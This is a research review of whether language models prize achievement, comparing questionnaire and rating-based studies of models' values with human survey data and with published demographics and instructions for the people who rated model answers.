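In August 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each chatbot completed it ten times. They compared the results with those of the 53,472 people on whom Schwartz and Cieciuch had tested the same questionnaire. For each value, Elyoseph and colleagues took the median of the 49 cultural groups' centred scores and tested whether each chatbot scored above or below it.

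All four chatbots scored below the median on Achievement, Power and "face" (the wish to protect one's public image), and above it on Universalism. Three of the four also scored above it on Self-Direction. Elyoseph and colleagues describe this profile as liberal and typical of modern Western cultures. The low Achievement scores are therefore evidence against the idea that a Western outlook in models brings a love of achievement with it.

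Elyoseph and colleagues counted the chatbots as agreeing on a value when three of them differed significantly from the median and the fourth came close, so "all four" may include one doubtful case. Their test divides the gap between a chatbot's score and the median by a measure of how much the score varied between runs, so even a small gap can be significant if the scores are consistent. For example, if a chatbot scores 0.1 below the median with a standard deviation of 0.05 over ten runs, the test statistic is about 6, well above the 2.53 needed for significance. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap would give only 0.6. A significant result therefore shows that a chatbot was reliably below the median, though possibly by very little, and about half of the cultural groups are below the median too.

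The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. Elyoseph and colleagues told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, then asked how well each statement reflected the personality its creators wanted. Because the question is about a company's intentions, a chatbot could answer it from what it has learned about how companies describe their assistants, which is more often as helpful and harmless than as ambitious. A second version of the prompt produced consistent answers, but it changed only minor wording, so it could not show whether the framing mattered.

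It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers about Achievement relate to its other answers as a person's would. Achievement and Power are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, so they should correlate positively, but across the 40 completed questionnaires their correlation was −0.07. Achievement's correlation with Benevolence, which is opposite it on the circle and should correlate negatively with it, was +0.26. Elyoseph and colleagues point to other pairs that fit the theory better, such as Achievement and Hedonism (+0.75). But 40 questionnaires from four chatbots are closer to four respondents than to forty, so none of these correlations is strong evidence.

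Elyoseph and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted the chatbots' choices in two dilemmas from mental health care. One dilemma set Universalism against Power, and the other set Self-Direction against Tradition. In all 80 answers, the chatbots chose the option that their scores predicted. Neither dilemma involved Achievement, so they did not test whether a chatbot's low Achievement score predicts what it would advise an ambitious patient.

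### Ratings of answers to real questions

Models have probably seen the PVQ in training, and its abstract portraits have little in common with what people ask a chatbot. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test to avoid both problems. They selected 104 real questions, 26 from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the American advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five contrasting answers to each, making 520 question–answer pairs.

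Han and colleagues distrusted the usual next step, which is to have someone label the value that each answer expresses. They took 20 items from each of two existing benchmarks, asked people whether they would say or do these things, and checked whether people who held the labelled value were the ones who agreed. This was true for one item from the first benchmark and two from the second. When they asked GPT-4o to write answers that expressed a given value, only 9 of its 80 answers appealed to people who held that value.

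So Han and colleagues used people's own values to choose the test items. They recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each answer on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The same people also filled in a 21-item version of the PVQ. An answer became a test item for Achievement if people who cared more about Achievement tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Models take the test by rating the same answers, and Han and colleagues centre the scores much as Schwartz does.

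Han and colleagues tested 44 models between February and April 2025. Achievement scored below the model's own average in 42 of them, and was lowest or tied for lowest among the ten values in 14. In the other two, both small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, achievement was only 0.01 and 0.03 above average. Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction generally scored highest.

| Model | Achievement | Power | Self-Direction | Benevolence |
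|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −0.41 | −0.30 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| o3-mini | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.79 | +0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.33 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.37 | −0.34 | +0.53 | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.34 | −0.20 | +0.70 | +0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B rated most kinds of answer about equally, while larger models mostly gave Achievement a lower priority. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the Achievement score fell from −0.03 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to −0.43 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The score could also change quickly between versions. Mistral Small scored −0.02 in its September 2024 version and −0.52 in its January 2025 version.

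These scores compare Achievement with a model's other values, not with people's scores. If most people scored −0.5 on the same items, GPT-4o's −0.41 would make it slightly more achievement-minded than they are. Han and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower claim than Elyoseph and colleagues' results do, namely that models agree less with answers that appeal to achievement-minded people than with other answers.

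Those answers are often not about success at all, as some of the published examples show.

| Question | Answer that people rated | Correlation with Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| What can I do if I feel lonely? | Contact family, old friends or colleagues | +0.49 |
| Which physical features do people find attractive in women? | Some value tall women who command presence | +0.38 |
| What is love? | Emotional connection, shared experience and dedication | +0.26 |
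| Was I wrong to make my stepson, 7, finish a video game level? | Perseverance is vital, but let him learn from the consequences of quitting | −0.32 |

The answers about loneliness and tall women pass the 0.3 threshold, so they count towards a model's Achievement score. A model could reject both and still agree that everyone should work harder. The answer about the stepson praises perseverance, yet achievement-minded people tended to disagree with it.

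Some of these links between answers and values are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction turns up by chance about 4 times in 100. Han and colleagues computed one for each of 520 answers and ten values, 5,200 in all, so chance alone would produce about 220 that strong. They found 549, so as many as two in five could be due to chance. Han and colleagues defend their items by showing that when an answer appeals to people who hold either of two values, those values are usually close together on Schwartz's circle. But chance would produce that pattern too, since people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours.

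Flukes in the item list would affect all 44 models in the same way, because they all rated the same answers. If achievement-minded people in one small sample happened to like an answer that most models rate low for being shallow, those models would all score lower on Achievement. So agreement among 42 models is much weaker evidence than 42 separate findings would be. But the 2023 study found the same tendency with Schwartz's own portraits, and Han and colleagues report that two other research teams found similar profiles with other methods.

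The test's questions are closer to real use than a questionnaire's because people really asked them. But Han and colleagues selected ones that divide opinion, so about half concern ethics and 40% relationships, while only 13.5% concern work or careers. The models also rated answers that GPT-4o had written, so a model might give a low rating to an answer about ambition and then write a similar one when a user asks for help.

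### A ranking that points the other way

The best evidence that models score high on achievement comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They put 242 WVS questions to 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 WVS respondents. They preceded each question with a description of a situation, varying the economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy. Each of these four factors had five levels, which made 625 situations and about 150,000 queries per model.

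The WVS does not sort its questions by Schwartz's values, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide which of the ten values each question concerned. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A respondent's score on a value is the average of their answers to the questions assigned to it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Achievement is among the three dominant values listed for 11 of 22 prominent models. It is first for Claude Opus 4.6, two small Llama models and two small Qwen models, second for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5-7B, and third for GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat model, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-8B. It is not in the top three for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

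Zhang and colleagues define a human group's dominant values as those with the highest average scores, and they appear to use the same definition for models. First place therefore means that Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed Achievement more strongly than any other value, not that it endorsed Achievement more strongly than people do. Centring would not change the order, because it subtracts the same number from all ten scores. But the order does depend on how easy the questions for each value are to agree with. Suppose the questions for Achievement include whether work is important in life, and those for Tradition include whether one goes to church every week. Most secular people would then appear to value Achievement above Tradition, even those who care little about achievement.

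Zhang and colleagues list the top three values for the average WVS respondent and for five clusters of respondents, and Achievement is in none of these lists. Taken at face value, this means that the questions do not automatically favour Achievement and that half the models rank it higher among their values than people do, which would support the premise that models score high on achievement.

The human lists are unreliable, however. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest cluster, 37% of respondents, as high in Stimulation and Self-Direction, but list its top values as Power, Universalism and Conformity. They describe another cluster, "Driven Achiever", as high in Power and Self-Direction, but list its top values as Universalism, Tradition and Conformity. In each case the description or the list must be wrong. Without a reliable human ranking, there is nothing to compare the models' ranking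 with.

The conversion from WVS questions to Schwartz's values is another weakness. All five language models assigned the question about how important friends are in one's life to Stimulation and Conformity, though it fits better under Benevolence as Schwartz defines it. Zhang and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Han and colleagues found that the labels they tested seldom matched the values of the people who agreed with the item, which is a general reason to worry about such labels. Zhang and colleagues' Achievement scores may therefore partly measure something else.

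At least seven models appear in both studies, in the same or nearly the same version. Han and colleagues found that all seven scored below their own average on Achievement. Zhang and colleagues placed Achievement among the top three values for four of them: GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat model, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ranked it third for GPT-4o, but Han and colleagues found it 0.24 to 0.41 below average in the three versions of GPT-4o they tested. Because the models are nearly the same, the conflict probably comes from how the studies measured values.

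The studies also conflict on whether reasoning raises or lowers Achievement scores. When Zhang and colleagues had models think step by step before answering, the average Achievement score rose by 0.047 on the 0–1 scale, the second-largest rise of any value. In Han and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from −0.33 to −0.48 with extended reasoning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from −0.37 to −0.39. Many current models reason before answering by default, so it would be useful to know which direction is right.

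Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that models fall outside the human range. They measured the distance between value profiles with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which compares both the average profile and the spread around it. The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were farther than that from even their closest country. Differences in the average profile account for about 92% of the squared distance between models and people. Errors in the conversion cannot easily explain the gap, because they affect people and models alike. The situations might explain it, because the models answered inside hundreds of imagined circumstances, while the people answered about their own lives. Claude Opus 4.6, which put Achievement first, was one of the less unusual commercial models overall.

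The evidence suggests that models released up to early 2025 give Achievement, as Schwartz defines it, a low priority. Two quite different methods support this, both using Schwartz's portraits, while the study that disagrees uses labels that language models chose. There is little evidence on later models, because Wightman and colleagues pooled their Achievement portraits with all the other questions. The remaining evidence is Zhang and colleagues' ranking, which is a reason to keep the question open, particularly for recent Claude models.

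### Low scores and advice about productivity

People who worry that models treat achievement as the measure of a good life are usually thinking of the advice models give. None of these three studies measured how often that advice centres on work or productivity. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* examined advice on personal dilemmas, but it scored individualism, not achievement. The studies therefore don't show that models push users towards achievement, but a low score on Schwartz's Achievement value would not rule it out.

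On the questionnaire, a model describes itself. One of the Achievement portraits describes a person who wants others to admire her abilities, and an assistant that claimed to be like her would sound vain. Han and colleagues suggest that models favour socially desirable answers because developers have trained them to follow instructions and to be safe. But a model that values Benevolence has every reason to help a user who wants a promotion, and its advice will be about winning the promotion. The same disposition could therefore lead a model to score low on Achievement and still give a lot of career advice.

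Another experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that the low Achievement score comes partly from the assistant's manner. They told GPT-4o that it was a person of a certain sex, age, political leaning, level of education or race, and repeated the test. Compared with GPT-4o's default answers, Achievement rose for 14 of the 17 personas, all except people over 80, left-wing people and people who had not finished high school. Benevolence fell for all 17. The rises in Achievement were small, at most 0.18 points. But GPT-4o's default answers are kinder and less ambitious than those it gives as almost any persona, so its default score may be a poor measure of what it predicts users want.

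Users also set the topic. Someone who asks how to get through a reading list faster has already decided that speed matters, and a good answer will reflect that. Much productive-sounding advice could come from such requests, even if the model has no preference for achievement. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tried to shift the values of two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, and in both they classed Achievement among the values that a change of prompt could shift. In the Llama model, Power and Tradition needed further training. If prompts can easily change how much weight models give achievement, the user's framing will often determine that weight.

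Readers may also see achievement where Schwartz would see another value. Suppose a retired bus driver asks a model how to spend his winters, and it tells him to pick a language, set a weekly target and log his progress. This advice may well be achievement-oriented in the broad sense, but Schwartz classes choosing one's own goals as Self-Direction, which models tend to rate highly. Schwartz's Achievement would apply only if the driver wanted to prove his competence by other people's standards. A model can therefore give advice full of plans and targets while rating Achievement low and Self-Direction high. Some reward models' preference for words about agency, which a later section traces to pretraining, is hard to interpret for the same reason, because agency covers independence as well as success.

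To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask models and people the same question about the bus driver's winters, without mentioning goals. If models recommended targets and logs much more often than people did, neither the user's request nor an assistant's modesty could explain the difference. Researchers could then use Han and colleagues' method to test whether the advice appeals most to people who value Achievement or to people who value Self-Direction.

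## Do young, educated or Western people prize achievement more?

Raters or writers could have passed on a high regard for achievement to language models only if they held it themselves. People who suspect that they did usually have young, educated Westerners in mind. Surveys of human values can show whether each of these traits is separately linked to prizing achievement. The results differ by trait and depend on whether the survey questions are about success or hard work.

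### The usual human order

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations rate Schwartz's ten values. Respondents rated single values, such as "ambitious" or "helpful", as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi then centred each sample's ratings around 4.

| Value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
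|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-Direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Achievement ranks sixth among adults and teachers and fourth among students. The order of values is roughly the same in most nations. When Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others, the typical correlation was about 0.9 in all three sets of samples. The clearest exceptions were the Black African samples, where respondents put Conformity first and gave unusually little weight to Self-Direction.

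Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that Achievement ranks in the middle because it both helps and harms a society. A society needs people to cooperate with those close to them, do productive work and get some satisfaction for themselves. Ambition helps with the work and the satisfaction, but people who are busy proving their own worth can neglect the group's aims and damage relations within it.

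They also point out that their Achievement value differs from the "need for achievement" that the psychologist David McClelland studied. His concept concerns a person's own standards, and they think it is closer to Self-Direction. Self-Direction ranks near the top almost everywhere, so most people want to set and reach their own goals, and training data from nearly any country could supply that wish.

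People do not put Achievement near the top of this order either, which makes the models' low Achievement scores less surprising. The main difference between people and the models in Han and colleagues' test is that people put Power last, 1.5 points below Achievement, while GPT-4o and several other models rated Achievement even lower than Power. The two tests used different items, so this difference may not be real. If Zhang and colleagues are right that Achievement is Claude Opus 4.6's top value, that model differs from all three groups in the table.

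### Age, education and gender

Schwartz reports how the ten values correlate with age, gender and years of schooling among about 35,000 people in 20 countries, using the European Social Survey of 2002–2003.

| Value | Being older | More schooling | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | −0.26 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Stimulation | −0.37 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
| Hedonism | −0.33 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
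| Self-Direction | −0.08 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Universalism | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Benevolence | +0.13 | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Security | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.11 |

In all 20 countries, younger people, more educated people and men tended to give Achievement a higher priority, but the differences are small. Age accounts for about 7% of the variation in Achievement scores (0.26² ≈ 0.07), schooling for 2% and gender for a little over 1%.

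Schwartz attributes the link with age mainly to stage of life. Young adults have to establish themselves at work and start a family, and other people expect them to prove themselves. By middle age, most people are close to the highest position they will reach. Retirement then takes away many of the remaining chances to succeed. Older people may also find it harder to do demanding tasks well.

Alternatively, younger generations may hold different values throughout their lives because they grew up in richer and safer countries. Schwartz expects this to make them care more about Hedonism, Stimulation and Self-Direction, but he makes no such prediction for Achievement. If he is right, a company that always hires people in their twenties will get slightly more achievement-minded raters, whatever decade they were born in.

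To estimate how much a young rater pool might matter, suppose age and Achievement correlate at −0.25 and the population's ages have a standard deviation of 18 years. A pool that averages 15 years younger than the population is 15/18 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations younger, so its expected Achievement score is 0.83 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the pool would outscore about 58% of the population, and a randomly chosen member would outscore a randomly chosen person from the population about 56% of the time.

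The same calculation predicts larger changes in other values than in Achievement. If models had taken on young raters' priorities, Stimulation (excitement and novelty) should have risen by 0.31 standard deviations and Security should have fallen by 0.22. Models in Han and colleagues' test instead tended to rate Security among their highest values, which is more typical of older people.

The correlation between schooling and Achievement probably overstates the effect of education. Schwartz suggests that constant grading teaches pupils to care about external standards, but he also notes that people who already value Achievement tend to stay in education longer. Part of the correlation also reflects age, because older Europeans on average left school earlier. If the correlation between age and schooling were −0.25, an invented but plausible figure, a regression on both would give standardized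 coefficients of only 0.08 for schooling and −0.24 for age. A pool 15 years younger than the population and one standard deviation more educated would then score about 0.28 standard deviations higher on Achievement. Using the raw correlations instead would give 0.36.

Schwartz and Bardi's averages also suggest that education alone matters little. Teachers have more schooling than the general public, but both groups rated Achievement 3.85. Students, who are educated and young, rated it 4.02. This fits the idea that youth accounts for more of the difference than education does, though the comparison is rough because the three sets of samples come from different lists of nations. Schwartz and Bardi themselves attribute the students' higher rating to academic work that requires them to meet socially defined standards.

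Gender would matter only in a very lopsided pool. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a correlation of −0.12 means that men score about 0.24 standard deviations higher than women. A pool that is 70% male would score only about 0.05 standard deviations above that population.

Unlike youth, the liberal opinions that make models look Western may go with slightly less interest in Achievement. Schwartz describes a study of 2,849 voters from the Rome region in the Italian election of 2001. Those who voted for the centre-right tended to give Achievement a slightly higher priority (a correlation of +0.08) and Universalism a considerably lower one (−0.28), after allowing for age, gender, income and education.

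### Americans and western Europeans

Schwartz compares whole societies on a different set of dimensions, which he calls cultural value orientations. One runs from Harmony, where the culture encourages people to fit into the natural and social world, to Mastery, where it encourages them to assert themselves and change that world to reach their goals. Four of the eight items in the later version of his Mastery index also define Achievement (ambitious, capable, influential and successful). The rest include independence, daring and choosing one's own goals, so Mastery is close to achievement orientation in the broad sense.

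*Values in the West* (Schwartz and Ros, 1995) compared schoolteachers in 46 nations and students in 41. Western Europeans prioritized Harmony over Mastery and equality over hierarchy. Americans gave more weight to Mastery and hierarchy than western Europeans did. Differences within the West were as large as those between the West and East Asia. "Western" is therefore a poor predictor of achievement orientation, because it groups the United States, which places unusual weight on Mastery, with western Europe, which favors Harmony.

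Schwartz and Bardi found a similar contrast with individual values. Between 1989 and 1995, about 1,700 students at five American universities rated Achievement 4.54, second only to Benevolence and 0.52 points above the average for students in all the nations studied. They rated Universalism 0.48 points below average. The four chatbots in Elyoseph and colleagues' study showed the opposite pattern, with less weight on Achievement and more on Universalism. If those chatbots absorbed the values of a particular group, it was probably not American students of the early 1990s.

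Schwartz and Bardi use these students to show why a group's own ranking of values can mislead. The students ranked Benevolence first and Achievement second, but their rating of Benevolence was close to the international average, while their rating of Achievement was exceptionally high.

The evidence that Americans especially value Achievement is strong for students but weak for the adult population. In a survey that also used Schwartz's questionnaire, white, mostly middle-class Americans from 49 states ranked Power and Achievement lowest of the ten values. American schoolteachers' ratings in Schwartz and Bardi's data correlated 0.95 with the average of the other nations, so their priorities overall were fairly typical. Youth and the pressure of university may partly explain why the students valued success so highly.

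Evidence from western Europe more consistently suggests that people there give achievement a low priority. Casanova, in *Human Values*, studied 13 European Union countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that solidarity with friends, equality and freedom initially ranked highest. Across 18 European countries, Achievement and Power also correlate strongly and negatively with gender equality. The Nordic countries are among the most gender-equal, and GPT models' answers most resemble theirs on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model that had copied all of their values would probably score low on Achievement.

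Wealthy societies with modern institutions outside the West do not necessarily score high on Achievement either. Schoolteachers in Singapore rated it 3.60, a quarter of a point below the average for teachers. They valued Security, Conformity and Tradition unusually highly.

### How much a person's country matters

Schwartz and Bardi put the American students' rating of Achievement at 1.7 standard deviations above the norm. This can't be compared with the much smaller figure for age until both are on the same scale, because Schwartz and Bardi's standard deviation measures how much national averages differ, and these differ much less than individuals do.

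Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's values depend on their country, using three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey (WVS) samples from 62 countries. In all three, they found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and they rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only Conformity was a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but that differs between cultures.

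Fischer and Schwartz also tested and ruled out two other explanations for this result. One was that people judge themselves against their neighbours, so an ambitious person in a very ambitious country might give a modest rating, which would hide a real national difference. The other was that people in different countries use rating scales differently.

By some estimates, up to 90% of the variation in value orientations is between individuals in the same country. If differences between countries account for the other 10% of the variation in Achievement, the standard deviation of national averages is √0.10 ≈ 0.32 times that of all individuals. A group 1.7 national standard deviations above the norm would then be about 0.54 individual standard deviations above it. On these assumptions, replacing a typical international pool of students with American students would raise Achievement more than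 twice as much as making a pool 15 years younger. The difference between Americans and western Europeans would probably be even larger.

Even so, students' scores would overlap heavily between countries. Under the same assumptions, roughly three in ten American students would value Achievement less than the average student worldwide. A company that wanted achievement-minded raters would do better to give applicants the questionnaire than to hire by nationality.

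### Wealth and the importance of work

Valuing success is different from thinking work should come first. Inglehart's theory of post-materialism predicts that people in rich societies will put less emphasis on work. As Schwartz summarizes the theory, people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards. Those who grow up insecure keep prioritizing materialist goals, meaning economic and physical security, while those who grow up safe and comfortable give more priority to self-expression and quality of life.

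If losing a job means hunger, parents have good reason to teach their children that hard work comes before almost everything else. Once wages are higher and the state pays pensions and unemployment benefits, an extra hour of work adds less to a family's safety, so leisure or an interesting job becomes more attractive by comparison. The prediction is therefore that the average emphasis on hard work falls as older generations die and people who grew up in comfort replace them.

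This fits Inglehart and Welzel's map, which places an emphasis on teaching children hard work at the survival end. The same theory suggests that people in poorer countries would agree more often that work is a duty and should always come first. It predicts less about people who want an absorbing or creative career, since such work is also self-expression. People in a rich society could therefore stop seeing work as a duty while many of them still make it the centre of their lives.

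Schwartz's account of how people adapt to circumstances suggests that wealth may have a different effect, leading people to value success more. He argues that people usually care more about values they can easily realize and less about those that circumstances block. Power and Security are exceptions, because people want them more when they lack them, but he does not list Achievement as one. Someone with access to good schools and many possible careers might therefore care more about success, even while feeling less obliged to work hard.

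This would explain why young Europeans can score higher than their grandparents on Achievement while being less materialist. For example, a graduate might want colleagues to admire her work but think that nobody should have to work on Sundays.

Korotayev, in *Human Values and Modernization*, gives another reason to doubt that wealth affects Achievement the same way everywhere. He measured modernization by income per person and the share of workers in different sectors of the economy. Modernization went with greater openness to change in both Europe and a region made up of Asia and North Africa. But the two regions followed different patterns on the axis that opposes self-enhancement (Achievement and Power) to self-transcendence. Korotayev thinks lasting differences between civilizations are a more plausible explanation than the East simply being at an earlier stage.

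### Crowdworkers

People who rate model answers are often crowdworkers or contractors, who may differ from others of the same age and nationality. Schwartz's samples consist of students, teachers and members of the general public, so they offer only indirect evidence about raters.

His account of adaptation suggests several effects of online piecework, though all are conjectures and some conflict. Uncertain pay should make Security and Power more important to workers. Choosing their own hours should lead them to value Self-Direction more, as people in jobs with more freedom come to do, but following detailed instructions should have the opposite effect. Approval scores might encourage Achievement, as school grades do, because workers who want more tasks have to meet someone else's standard.

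It is just as unclear what kind of person chooses such work. A nurse who rates answers after her shift may be unusually ambitious or have an unexpected bill to pay. Long hours on a platform are therefore poor evidence that a worker sees work as a duty.

AI companies could find out whether their raters value achievement unusually highly by giving them the 21 portraits from the European Social Survey and comparing their answers with those of people of the same age, sex, schooling and country. Without that comparison, a high score might reflect only the raters' youth. The companies would also need to ask a few World Values Survey questions about work, because raters might value success highly and still think work should not come first.

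Until someone makes that comparison, a pool's age and country are a better guide to how much its members prize achievement than their doing gig work. University-educated American men in their twenties would probably score above average on Achievement, while middle-aged Dutch women with degrees and liberal politics would probably score below it. Both pools are WEIRD, and their members would probably agree far more about divorce and homosexuality than about the importance of success. Raters from a poorer country might stress hard work more than either group, so replacing Western raters with them could strengthen a model's emphasis on work, if raters' values carry over to the model.

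## Who rates model answers, and what are they told to prefer?

Most public data about raters comes from a handful of papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between 2020 and 2022. The raters they describe were mostly well educated and often young, but only some of the pools were Western. OpenAI was already using raters from poorer countries when it built the predecessor of ChatGPT, and in a survey of that team, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. The surveys covered raters' demographics but not their values, so age, schooling and nationality are the only evidence they offer, and only indirectly, about whether raters valued achievement.

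### OpenAI's contractors

For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

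OpenAI's researchers screened candidate raters with a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the replies out of 7. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. They aimed for 75% agreement and a score of 6, but treated both as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. For legal reasons, they could not hire by nationality or age.

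Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35, and seventeen had a degree, including seven with a master's. Most came from non-Western countries. The percentages for nationality fit 18 respondents: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their contractors mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, that is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asian, because Americans and Filipinos together make up seven of the 18.

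More than half the team did not answer the survey, so even these figures are uncertain. Americans made up about 8% of the team if none of the other 22 or so contractors was American, and about 63% if all of them were. An American majority is therefore possible, though the survey gives no reason to expect one.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 of the people who compared summaries of Reddit posts for an earlier OpenAI project. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. OpenAI recruited both teams partly through Upwork and Scale AI, yet the American share in the later survey was less than half that in the earlier one. With samples this small, some of the difference may be due to chance.

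OpenAI hired 56 contractors for WebGPT, a model that looked up its answers on the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, but gives no figures for their age or nationality. Five of the contractors produced about half the data, so who those five were matters much more than what the average contractor was like.

### Crowdworkers at Anthropic and Google

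Anthropic's early raters were American residents. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited them mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers also tried workers from other countries but found the quality of their data considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. If the checks rewarded fluent American English, selecting for good writing would also have selected for nationality.

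At first, about 20 people produced 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept on the best as "select" workers. In the survey, the select workers were younger and more educated than the others.

| Pool | Respondents | Nationality or residence | Age | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% under 30 | 86% |
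| OpenAI, WebGPT (2021) | no survey of demographics reported | not reported | not reported | "usually", no figure |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 74% under 35 | 89% |
| Anthropic, general workers (2022) | 115 | all living in the US | 25% under 35 | 64% |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | 28 | all living in the US | 46% under 35 | 71% |

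The figures for Anthropic's general workers also appear in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The counts match almost line by line, so Anthropic probably published the same survey twice. Only about a third of the 324 workers answered it. The study compares the respondents' education with that of the American public, 32.9% of whom have a degree.

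Google's raters for LaMDA, a dialogue model, also skewed young. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. They expected this because of how they had recruited raters, and they warn that the pool might not reflect the model's users.

Education is the only trait that all these pools clearly share. The average age, estimated from the midpoints of age brackets, was about 32 for InstructGPT's respondents and about 43 for Anthropic's general workers. Under the earlier assumptions about age and Achievement, that 11-year gap would make InstructGPT's rating team about 0.15 standard deviations higher on Achievement, a small difference that nationality could easily outweigh.

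None of this describes the people who rate answers for today's models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values such training reflects, uses the InstructGPT team as its example and notes that OpenAI discloses few details. Anyone who claims that young Westerners taught GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 to value success is therefore guessing who the raters were.

### PRISM, a pool recruited for variety

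Academic researchers have shown that a much broader pool is possible. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and their values, which they described in their own words. They then talked with several of 21 language models and scored the competing answers. Participants chose the subject of some conversations, and in others the researchers asked them to bring up their values or a controversial subject.

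Unlike the tables above, PRISM links each score to the person who gave it. A researcher could pick out participants who wrote about ambition or hard work and check whether they preferred different advice. But the pool was limited to online workers who could hold these conversations in English, and many were Westerners. PRISM is also a research dataset, so it is evidence of how people's preferences differ and not of whose preferences companies have used.

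### What the instructions leave open

Raters' values can affect a model only where the instructions leave them a choice. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, helps with the task, and is clear and not too long. Raters put helpfulness first during training, but usually truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

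OpenAI's researchers wrote sample prompts to imitate real requests, including one for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A rater who thinks people worry too much about their careers should still prefer five good ideas to an essay praising leisure, because the user asked for ideas. The instructions therefore favour a career-centred answer whatever the rater's values. But if both answers list five ideas, one about winning a promotion and the other about taking a sabbatical, the instructions don't settle which is better, and the rater's own view of success could affect the choice.

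The users who supply the prompts also influence what the model learns. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues point out that for most of the project OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's network. If those people often asked for help with work, the model was trained mostly on work tasks, regardless of who rated its answers.

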